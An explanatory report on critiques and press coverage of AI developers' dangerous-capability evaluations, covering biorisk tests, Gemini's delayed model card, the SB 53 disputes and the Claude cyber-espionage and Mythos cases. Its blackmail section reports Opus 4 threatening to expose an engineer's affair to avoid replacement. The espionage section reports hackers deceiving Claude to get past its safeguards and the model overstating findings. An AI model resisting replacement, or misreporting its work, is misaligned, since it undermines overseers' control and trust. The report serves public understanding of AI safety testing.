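Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a website that monitors AI developers' safety practices, thought the companies were too quick to call models safe. His essay *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* covers OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. All three publish test results to justify their view that a model's abilities are not too dangerous, but Stein-Perlman found that they usually didn't explain how the results supported that conclusion.

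OpenAI is his clearest example. On three of its four biology tests, o3 matched or substantially beat experts. It did so well on the fourth that OpenAI described the test as close to saturation, the point at which a test can no longer tell strong models apart. OpenAI still placed o3 below its "High" threshold, describing its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. It did not explain what kept o3 below the threshold or what result would have put it above. Google DeepMind published scores from six multiple-choice tests without human scores for comparison. Anthropic justified the lighter safeguards for Sonnet 4 partly by repeating that it was less capable than Opus 4, which does not show that Sonnet 4 is safe.

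Stein-Perlman also argued that weak elicitation leads companies to underestimate their models. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, for instance by giving it the right tools or several attempts. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind's score on a test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 once the company counted several attempts. Real users can retry and fix problems too, so he considers the higher figures closer to the truth.

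This argument is less convincing for biology. AI Lab Watch describes the examples as "cherry-picked", and they all come from tests of hacking or AI research. In its biology tests, Anthropic used versions of the model without safeguards where it could, provided search and research tools, and counted the best of five attempts on at least one long task. Outsiders can't check how well it did this, which is part of Stein-Perlman's complaint.

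Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI, a research institute, reviewed the biorisk tests of eight developers. On 13 June, Ho and Berg (2025) concluded in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that the tests did not give strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons.

Part of the problem is the kind of test companies rely on. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg considered a low score on such a test good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score ambiguous. They rated the Virology Capabilities Test the most informative of the common tests and thought Anthropic was probably mistaken to call it saturated, since the best model scored only 43.8%.

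Ho and Berg could learn little about the other tests, and used Anthropic's trial of written plans to show why. If the maximum score is 100%, a group that would score 25% without the model can at most quadruple its result. The ratio of 5 that marked "significant additional risk" would have required a score of 125%. Anthropic did not publish the scale, so they could not tell whether this was a real error. Stein-Perlman called the trial's thresholds "absurd". Another weakness of a ratio is that it depends heavily on the comparison group. If the internet-only group had scored 12%, the same 63% from the Opus 4 group would have given a ratio above 5, although the assisted plans would have been no better.

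Finally, the tests assessed only written plans, so they did not address sceptics' strongest objections, that an attacker also needs manual skill and a well-equipped laboratory. Ho and Berg took these objections seriously, but they suspected that people overstate the importance of manual skill and noted that quite a few people already have access to laboratories. They concluded that the danger was plausible but unproven, and that Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3.

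Both critiques fault the reports for not linking test scores to what a person could do in the real world, but they examine different claims. Stein-Perlman considers the claim that a model is safe enough for ordinary safeguards and finds strong scores that nobody has explained, while Ho and Berg consider the claim that amateurs can now build weapons and find no test that comes close to building one. The two critiques are compatible, because ambiguous evidence can justify extra protection for Opus 4 while making the lighter treatment of other models harder to defend. OpenAI kept its o3 model below "High" even though o3 had easily outscored experts on the same virology test, although the company had already introduced early versions of its new safeguards for that model.

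Both critiques would support some of the same improvements. Developers could explain the scale of each test and publish in advance the result that would change their decision. Neither step would require them to reveal anything dangerous about biology.

### What Anthropic said in reply

Anthropic came closest to replying on 5 September, in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), which answers an imagined sceptic and names neither critic. Anthropic accepted that trials of written plans are imperfect substitutes for real situations, but maintained that they show a model could plausibly help a non-expert more than the internet does. It described its own trial as an important update to RAND's exercise with 2023 chatbots, and attributed the different result to better models.

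Anthropic also disclosed a small laboratory trial from 2024, in which eight people followed basic biology procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Claude made no detectable difference, and both groups did surprisingly well. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of a barrier than many believe. The trial is weak evidence about how novices would do on difficult tasks, because it was small and its procedures were basic. Anthropic acknowledged both limits and was helping to pay for a larger trial.

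This addresses Ho and Berg's concern about physical work better than it addresses Stein-Perlman's. The post repeats the results of the written trial without explaining the thresholds or the scoring scale, so it leaves the question about the 125% unanswered.

### OpenAI's "High" classification

On 18 June 2025, OpenAI announced that it expected upcoming models to reach the "High" level in biology. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) defines this as meaningful assistance that enables novices with basic relevant training to create biological or chemical threats. The company conceded that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how people would make such weapons and cannot definitively predict misuse. It argued against waiting for an attack before deciding which safeguards were sufficient.

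A month later, on 17 July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks for its user. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) treats the launch as "High" in biology and chemistry, but acknowledges that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is how the company defines the threshold. Its position was therefore much the same as Anthropic's on Opus 4. OpenAI used almost the same sentence about the thinking version of GPT-5, its next major model.

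It is unclear what had changed since o3. Stein-Perlman, in AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, observed that the new product performed about as well as o3 on OpenAI's tests of dangerous capabilities. But *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reported that it appeared riskier than earlier models on certain safety tests. If the scores were broadly similar, OpenAI treated the two models differently largely as a matter of judgement, which is what Stein-Perlman had complained about in the earlier reports. He also pointed out that OpenAI was for the first time relying on its safeguards to justify calling a system safe. Outsiders therefore need to know how well the safeguards work as well as how capable the model is.

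The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, was more favourable. Its *Risky Business* praised OpenAI for choosing the higher classification without definitive proof and recommended the approach to other developers.

Boaz Barak, who worked at OpenAI, defended the decision on social media. He wrote that some people thought models supplied only what a search engine could find, which "may have been true in 2024" but no longer was. He argued that materials are less of an obstacle for biological weapons than for nuclear ones, so safety depends more on how scarce knowledge and laboratory skill are. Lentzos and colleagues had also ranked skill above materials, but concluded that information from a chatbot would not get an attacker far. Barak and Lentzos's group therefore disagreed about how much of that skill a person can learn from a model.

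### How the press reported the warnings

TIME was the first to publish the Opus 4 story. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the magazine published it on the day of the release, briefly withdrew it and then restored it. In TIME's article, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Perrigo opened with the possibility that the newest models might help terrorists engineer a pandemic. He quoted Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, as saying that the company's modelling suggested a novice might be able to synthesise something like COVID. A few paragraphs later, Perrigo explained that Anthropic was not certain of the danger and might relax the safeguards. He also quoted Kaplan as saying "we can't rule it out".

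Perrigo's account of the company's reasoning was the fullest in the general press. He mentioned the uplift trials but not the scores or group sizes, and reported only that performance with Opus 4 was "significantly greater". He quoted no biologist or other outside specialist on the evidence.

Neither Axios nor Fortune mentioned either critique in its reports on OpenAI's warnings, although Ho and Berg's article was already public, having appeared five days before Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). Axios did include a useful limit on the claim from Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said the company was worried about people copying known threats rather than inventing new ones. Futurism, a technology site with a sceptical tone, first gave the opposite impression, writing that OpenAI was "bragging" that its models might be capable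 of building "brand-new bioweapons", and turned to Heidecke's clarification only afterwards. As in early 2024, suspicion about a company's motives reached readers more easily than criticism of its tests.

In *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk of aiding*, Nolan (2025) reported the June warning for Fortune the next day. The summary above the article described "High" as OpenAI's highest risk tier, but "Critical" is higher. Fortune's July headline was that ChatGPT agent "has the ability to aid" the development of bioweapons. In *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*, Nolan (2025) first wrote that the rating meant the model could meaningfully help novices, then reported further down that OpenAI called the rating precautionary and had no definitive evidence. Someone who read only the headline would have mistaken an unproven possibility for a finding.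 Nolan also quoted Barak's posts, so her readers saw the old objection about search engines in the words of an OpenAI employee who rejected it.

Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) has a less cautious headline than its text, which says the model "might" raise the risk. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), a December story about cyberattacks, expressed no such uncertainty when it looked back at ChatGPT agent, which it said "did indeed rate" high.

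### Blackmail and the biological decision

Opus 4's system card contained another result that was much easier to turn into a story. Anthropic had placed the model in a fictional company and let it read emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair, and did so in 84% of runs even when the emails said the replacement was more capable and shared its values. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave only two options, blackmail or accepting replacement, and reported that the model strongly preferred ethical means, such as pleading by email, when they were available.

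The blackmail finding concerns loss of control rather than misuse, and Anthropic did not give it as a reason for activating ASL-3, but some coverage connected the two. Xataka On's *Claude 4 Envisions a Future Where AI Models Could Blackmail* described the blackmail and wrote that Anthropic had activated ASL-3 "in response", which would have given readers the wrong reason for the decision. The article then discussed biological weapons as a separate subject.

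On 24 May, two days after the release, Fortune (2025) opened with the blackmail and mentioned ASL-3 only at the end. It described the risk as help with "the development of weapons", without naming biological ones. It reported that Anthropic had not ruled out that the lower safeguards were enough. But it then said that models in the third category "meet more dangerous capability thresholds", which Anthropic had not established for Opus 4. Nolan mentioned the model again in Fortune on 19 June, describing the ASL-3 classification and adding that the model had "made headlines" for blackmail.

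Perrigo's article of 22 May did not mention the blackmail. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025), published on 27 May by the trade site TechRepublic, led with the safeguards, but its opening named chemical and nuclear weapons and left out the biological ones that had prompted the decision. Of these three dated articles from the first week, one led with blackmail and two with the safeguards, which is too small a sample to show which subject received more coverage overall. Still, a reader of Fortune's first report could have learned a good deal about Opus 4 without finding out that Anthropic's main worry was biological weapons.

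## Google's late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it promoted as its most capable model yet, without the model card that normally describes its safety tests. This omission was simpler to explain than the criticisms of Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests, which most readers could not follow without an explanation of comparison groups and scoring scales. A specialist newsletter objected, Fortune covered the missing card about two weeks after the release, and in August some 60 British politicians made the complaint in a letter to the head of Google DeepMind.

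### Five weeks without the test results

Transformer called the release one of the most irresponsible in recent memory. It pointed out that Google's announcement did not contain the word "safety".

On 2 April a Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that the safety documents were "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The next day Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, told the technology site TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and that a model card would follow at the full launch. TIME later noted that Google had already given the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

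*Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release, but lacked the results that matter most for catastrophic misuse. In it, Google promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon". On 28 April, Google expanded the card to 17 pages and added details of specific evaluations. According to TIME, Google concluded that the model had made "significant" but not yet dangerous progress in areas including hacking. In the introduction to the 9 May version, Google no longer promised regular reports on dangerous capabilities and wrote only that it might update its cards from time to time.

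For almost five weeks, anyone who wanted to know the test results had to take Google's word for them. The delay does not show that the model was dangerous or that Google had failed to test it.

### What Google had promised

The complaint rested mainly on a pledge that Google and 15 other companies made at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. The UK government first published the pledge on 21 May 2024 as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*. According to the full text in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, the companies promised to assess risks before deploying a model and to be publicly transparent about how they did so. They also promised to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments took part in the assessments. They could withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion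 to the public benefit.

The pledge sets no deadline for publishing test results and does not mention model cards, so the 22-day delay was not a clear breach. Google's silence about its testers is a better example of one. Google had not answered Fortune's questions about whether the British or American government institutes had examined the model, and its 28 April update mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them.

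An earlier promise, made at the White House in July 2023, applies more directly to the missing card. Google and other companies agreed to publish reports on major new models, including tests of dangerous capabilities as far as they could responsibly disclose them. Nolan and Kahn cited this pledge, the Seoul commitments and a code of conduct from the G7 group of large economies, while the British politicians relied only on the Seoul commitments.

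### The letter from British politicians

Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025) shows that by July, Parliament had already received a written question about whether Google had kept its Seoul commitments when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. The minister Feryal Clark replied that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements. She added that the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, was in discussions with the major developers.

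PauseAI UK, an activist group, organised the open letter of 29 August, and its volunteers emailed their representatives asking them to sign. News reports gave 60 signatories, but PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) lists 63, made up of 14 members of the House of Commons, 22 of the House of Lords and 27 of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The signatories asked Google DeepMind to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish a timetable for future safety reports, and to say who tests each model and when.

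The signatories wrote that "a month later, only a minimal 'model card' appeared", but the minimal card came after three weeks, and a much fuller version was available after a month. They were right that Google had said little about outside testing. They also warned of human extinction but did not mention biological weapons or cyberattacks. TIME, which received the letter before publication, added that experts feared AI could help bioterrorists and hackers.

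Google also gave TIME the most useful new fact, that it had shared the model with the AI Security Institute only after the public release. In Fortune, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) included Google's assurance that its models undergo checks "including by U.K. AISI" but not the timing, so readers could easily have concluded that government experts had examined the model before its release. The article also left out the April update, and both outlets dated the Seoul summit to February 2024, three months too early. MLex's *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers* (2025) covered the story for a trade audience on 1 September.

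### Why a missing document is easy to report

A reporter can check whether a document exists without knowing any biology. The release date, the card's date and the text of the pledge are public, and a company's refusal to answer a simple question is news. Comparisons with everyday products are also easy to make. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Fortune that nobody would put a car or plane on the market and look into its safety later. The Bishop of Oxford, who signed the letter, told TIME that the release was like selling an untested car.

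Stein-Perlman objected that Google published biology scores without human scores for comparison. This objection is harder to report, because readers must first understand why the comparison matters. The politicians asked when Google would publish its results and who had done the testing, but not whether the tests were good.

The complaint that a safety report is missing loses much of its force once a company publishes something. The day after the first card appeared, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quoted a governance expert who called it "meager" and "worrisome". *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025) reported similar criticism a day later. Readers could check the publication date, but they had to trust experts on what a good report should contain. News coverage differed even on the card's length, which Fortune gave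 as six pages and TIME as eight.

Google's delay was not unusual. TIME reported that OpenAI had also taken 22 days to publish the safety report for its Deep Research tool and that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had published none for Grok 4. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, said the group had chosen Google because DeepMind is based in London.

### School grades for AI companies

Another way to make technical criticism easy to report is to turn it into grades. The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), from July 2026, covers nine companies. The institute is a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology. Its index uses 37 indicators in six areas, three of which bear most directly on the tests and reports discussed here:

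| Company | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
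| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

Seven researchers and governance experts judged the companies on public information and material the companies supplied, according to an AFP report in NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The format rewards companies for disclosing more. In the previous edition, five leading companies answered the institute's survey for the first time (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*).

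The grades are less precise than they look. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C between the two editions, but its latest score is 0.02 points short of a C+. The overall grade also combines preparation for catastrophic misuse with current harms and corporate governance. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned that the scores do not certify how safely any individual model performs.

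Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, and all four finished in the bottom five. Their low grades may be due to poor practices or to the judges having less information. Mistral, which releases models that anyone can download and modify, told AFP that the framework did not suit its approach.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with companies weakening their commitments, while AFP emphasised "existential" threats. Both reported that Anthropic's C+ was the best grade, but AFP swapped DeepSeek and Z.ai, placing DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth.

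### The Oxford review of benchmarks

In November 2025 the Guardian reported on *Measuring what Matters* (Bean and colleagues, 2025), a study of the tests themselves led by the Oxford Internet Institute. Its 29 expert reviewers assessed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. The study focused on construct validity, which means whether a test measures what it claims to measure. A test of "harmlessness", for instance, needs a clear definition of harmlessness and questions that represent it fairly.

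Only about 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Without them, a difference due to chance can look like progress in a ranking, such as when one model answers 74 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 70.

The Guardian's headline described flaws in hundreds of tests of AI safety and effectiveness. That number made a technical argument easy to grasp, but the reviewers studied published academic benchmarks, many of which were unrelated to weapons or hacking. They did not audit the private tests that companies use to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. Their findings are a good reason to ask how a company validated its tests, but they do not show that any particular safety decision was wrong.

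### The Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI

In February 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating California's SB 53. The law, in force since January, requires major developers to publish their own safety frameworks and follow them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the allegation five days after OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

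OpenAI was treating the model as "High" for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that the company's framework required special safeguards at this rating, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. Those safeguards concern loss of control, such as a model deceiving its operators or sabotaging research, rather than misuse by customers.

OpenAI called its framework's wording "ambiguous" in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy, but it acknowledged that it lacked robust tests for this and had relied on indirect measures.

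The system card contains evidence for both sides. OpenAI wrote that the model's hacking results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw it make progress over tens of hours of analysis. But the model solved none of the multi-stage scenarios in one test by Irregular, an outside security firm. OpenAI had not set a firm threshold for long-range autonomy, so outsiders could not check whether the model fell below it.

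The critics have the stronger case on the wording, because OpenAI admitted its framework could give the impression that the safeguards were mandatory. The company should have clarified the rule before releasing a model the rule might cover. Whether this broke the law is a separate question. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied, and the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

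An accusation of lawbreaking is easy to put in a headline, but it also makes editors cautious. On the day of publication, Fortune changed its headline to make clear that OpenAI disputed the claim, and it moved the company's denial higher in the story. Nolan explained the argument about autonomy well but did not mention that, by OpenAI's account, the disputed wording concerned models running inside the company. Readers may therefore have thought it was about protecting the public from the released product.

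In July 2026 the Midas Project argued that SpaceXAI may have violated SB 53 by releasing Grok 4.5 without the required transparency reports, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*. The complaint was similar to the one about Gemini, but Google's critics in 2025 could cite only voluntary pledges, while a missing report can now lead to a legal penalty in California.

### Reporting standards for biological tests

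Requiring companies to publish a report does not ensure that outsiders can interpret it. The STREAM checklist addresses this by asking developers to explain how they built and ran each test, how they interpreted the result, and how people performed on the same test. The checklist is voluntary, and developers' reporting is uneven.

OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3-Codex includes several details of this kind. In a test of 108 questions about faulty laboratory procedures, OpenAI compared its models with 19 PhD scientists, whose median score was 42%. For another test, it gave the score it used as an indicative threshold. It also gave refusal rates and explained that it counts refusals as correct answers when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, so a model cannot appear less capable by declining to answer.

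But OpenAI did not explain how it weighed the results against each other. All the models it compared did better than the median expert on virology troubleshooting and worse on the 108 questions. OpenAI kept the "High" biology rating it had given earlier GPT-5 models, without stating which result would have changed that rating. Most other developers probably disclose less. In the 2026 AI Safety Index, six of the nine companies received a D+ or lower for information sharing, so they are unlikely to meet a standard as detailed as STREAM.

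## Cyberattack warnings: the 2025 espionage report and Claude Mythos Preview

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its Claude model to do most of the work in a spying campaign. In April 2026 it announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and withheld it from the public because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws. Neither case involved catastrophic damage, but Anthropic presented both as signs that serious cyberattacks were becoming much easier, and critics called both claims exaggerated. Outsiders could test much of the second claim but had almost no way to check the first.

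### The espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it named GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. The hackers worked through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, after deceiving the model about their purpose.

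Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In a shorter summary for general readers, Anthropic said people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. It believed the operation was the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out without substantial human intervention.

Anthropic did not explain how it calculated the percentage, and other ways of counting give different answers. In one example from the full report, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes, so the model's share of the time was between 86% and 99%. But people made all the decisions to go ahead with a break-in. Anthropic could also see only activity inside its own product. If the hackers spent weeks building the software that directed Claude, or checked its results by hand, the company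 would have missed much of that work. The human share may therefore have been well above 10–20%.

The hackers had to check Claude's results because it frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data, including login details that did not work. Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. In its public summary, Anthropic mentioned the invented login details but replaced the statement that Claude frequently overstated its findings with the milder remark that it "didn't always work perfectly".

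### Too little evidence to check

Security researchers mainly objected that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence. Reports on hacking groups usually list indicators of compromise, such as the internet addresses and files the attackers used, so that other organisations can search their records for the same attackers. Anthropic listed none, named no victims and gave no evidence for its "high confidence" that the Chinese state was behind the campaign.

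Anthropic may have had good reasons for this. Victims often want to stay anonymous, and the company said it had shared information with the authorities, industry partners and affected organisations. Some of these recipients may have been able to confirm parts of the account, but the public could not.

Some of the published evidence was also weaker than Anthropic suggested. The company argued that the pace of the operation proved the model was working autonomously. A rate of several requests per second rules out a person typing each one, but it doesn't show how well the model chose its next step, since ordinary scanning software also works faster than any human.

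Anthropic's summary first gave that pace as "thousands of requests per second". On 14 November, the day after publication, the company corrected this to thousands of requests in total, "often multiple per second". The note at the foot of the summary lists only this correction and an added link to the full report, and includes nothing about the complaint of missing evidence.

Researchers also disagreed about what the campaign would mean if Anthropic's account was accurate. The hackers relied overwhelmingly on standard, freely available security tools, which worried Anthropic because less skilled groups could copy the approach. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reported the opposite reaction, that the case showed only that AI speeds up attacks, which security professionals already knew. Faster attacks can still be more dangerous if they let one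 team pursue 30 targets at once, but a handful of successes does not show how much harm the extra speed caused.

### How the doubts reached the news

On 14 November, Fortune (2025) based its story largely on Anthropic's statements, although it included the company's view that a fully autonomous attack was still unlikely. The same day, SecureWorld's *China-Linked Hackers Used AI to Automate Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) repeated Anthropic's main claims for security professionals.

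Other outlets put the doubts in their headlines. Live Science, which writes for a general audience, reported in *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* that experts questioned how autonomous the operation had been. The German technology news site Heise asked in *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* whether Anthropic's claim was true. *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy*, in a newsletter for AI developers, opened with the objections of independent security researchers.

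Criticism of the 2024 and 2025 biology tests had rarely reached such a wide audience, but this time readers didn't need to understand statistics to ask how much of the work the humans had done.

The simplified doubts were not always accurate, however. TechRadar described a claim of "fully" AI-orchestrated attacks, which Anthropic had not made. It said the company had probably inflated the model's role, but accepted that AI had done roughly 80–90% of the work. It argued that people must still have been vital because AI can only copy and not think, which is a general opinion about AI rather than evidence about this campaign.

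### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could use. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in a line of video software code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

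Anthropic expected models with similar abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would not use them safely. It wanted defenders to find and fix the worst flaws first. It also needed better safeguards to detect and block dangerous answers, and planned to test them on a less capable model before releasing anything as strong as Mythos Preview to everyone.

Anthropic first gave access to eleven partner organisations, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

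This time Anthropic gave outsiders something to examine by publishing details of several flaws that the software's developers had already fixed. For many others it published a cryptographic hash, which reveals nothing about a document but lets people confirm later that nobody has changed it. Outsiders still had to take Anthropic's word for the total of "thousands".

### The first reactions

Commentators disagreed within a day of the announcement. The programmer Simon Willison wrote on 7 April that the restriction "sounds necessary to me" (Willison (2026), *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*). According to Marcus's *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, Thomas Friedman worried in his *New York Times* column about children accidentally blowing up the power grid. Marcus himself wrote the day after the announcement, "I feel that we were played."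 He thought the public had received too strong a warning, whereas in 2024 he had found OpenAI's biology study too reassuring.

Two weeks later, Ars Technica (2026) described a raging debate over whether the model marked the start of an era of AI-assisted hacking or whether Anthropic was promoting a fairly normal improvement. *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, said that despite this disagreement, governments clearly thought they needed verification independent of Anthropic. The company was already discussing the model with American officials, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had early access.

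JPMorganChase was the only bank among the launch partners. Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Evaluation* reported that Anthropic had also arranged to brief the Financial Stability Board, the international body that monitors risks to the financial system.

The technical objections appeared much sooner than in the earlier cases. Walsh's critique of OpenAI's biology study took almost seven weeks to appear in print. Marcus's objections took a day, and a rival company was running its own tests within two days. Checking a claim about a repaired flaw in public software requires a computer and some expertise, but no laboratory, volunteers or special permission.

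### The UK institute's simulated attacks

The most useful independent evidence came from AISI, which had tested models' hacking abilities since 2023 and so could compare Mythos Preview with earlier models. AISI's hardest tests are cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to complete. AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to do it.

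In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had completed all of them. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. In a separate set of short hacking exercises, it solved 73% of the expert-level problems, which no model could solve before April 2025.

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate, which could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. A low rate might still be enough for an attacker, because a model that succeeds 30% of the time would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts.

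In practice, the first failure might alert the victim. AISI's simulation left out this danger because it had no active defenders, lacked common defensive tools and did not penalise actions that would set off an alarm. The model also started with access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once inside, but could not say for sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

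AISI then received a newer version. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that this version completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model already available to the public, completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10.

The increase from three successes to six could be luck. If nine successes fell at random among the two sets of ten attempts, the newer version would get six or more of them about 18% of the time. But the newer version also completed a range that the earlier version never had, which makes a real improvement more likely. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, identifies the newer version as the one Anthropic's partners had received on 7 April. News reports of the first test therefore described a weaker model than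 the one already in use.

If no earlier model could finish AISI's undefended range alone, the people directing GTG-1002's espionage campaign probably did more than give a few routine approvals. But AISI's results do not contradict Anthropic's report, because a model can do most of the work in an attack without being able to carry out the whole attack alone.

Coverage of AISI's tests conveyed their limits better than much of the reporting on biology did. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* mentioned the weak defences in its headline and the absence of defenders in its opening summary. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* overstated the model's limits. It reported that AISI had found the model unable to attack hardened networks reliably, although AISI had not tested it on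 any. In May, The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* said in its headline that the model had passed all of the agency's simulations, of which there were two.

### Was the model a leap or part of a trend?

Marcus gave three reasons for calm. Anthropic had tested the model under easier conditions than a real attacker would face, cheap models could already do some of the same work, and Mythos Preview was only incrementally better than other recent models. In *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, Newport developed the last point. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% on a well-known cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 66.6% for Opus 4.6. Newport considered this solid progress but no "nightmarish leap".

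The benchmark, CyberGym, was poorly suited to showing a large improvement. A model is given the description of a known vulnerability and must make the software crash, so the benchmark does not test whether the model can find unknown flaws. Epoch AI also thought that about 5% of the tasks lacked a specific enough description, which would leave little room for scores above 83%. However, Epoch AI also used a revised score of 74% for Opus 4.6, which makes the gap Newport described even smaller.

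Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can build exploits. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of one to five. The overlap between these ranges leaves the size of Mythos Preview's lead uncertain, but individual tests show where it was largest:

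| Test | Mythos Preview, early version | Mythos Preview, April version | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Last Ones", full completions | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| "Cooling Tower", full completions | None | 3 of 10 | None |
| ExploitBench, known browser flaws exploited at the most severe level | Not given | 16–18 of 41 | 1–2 of 41 |

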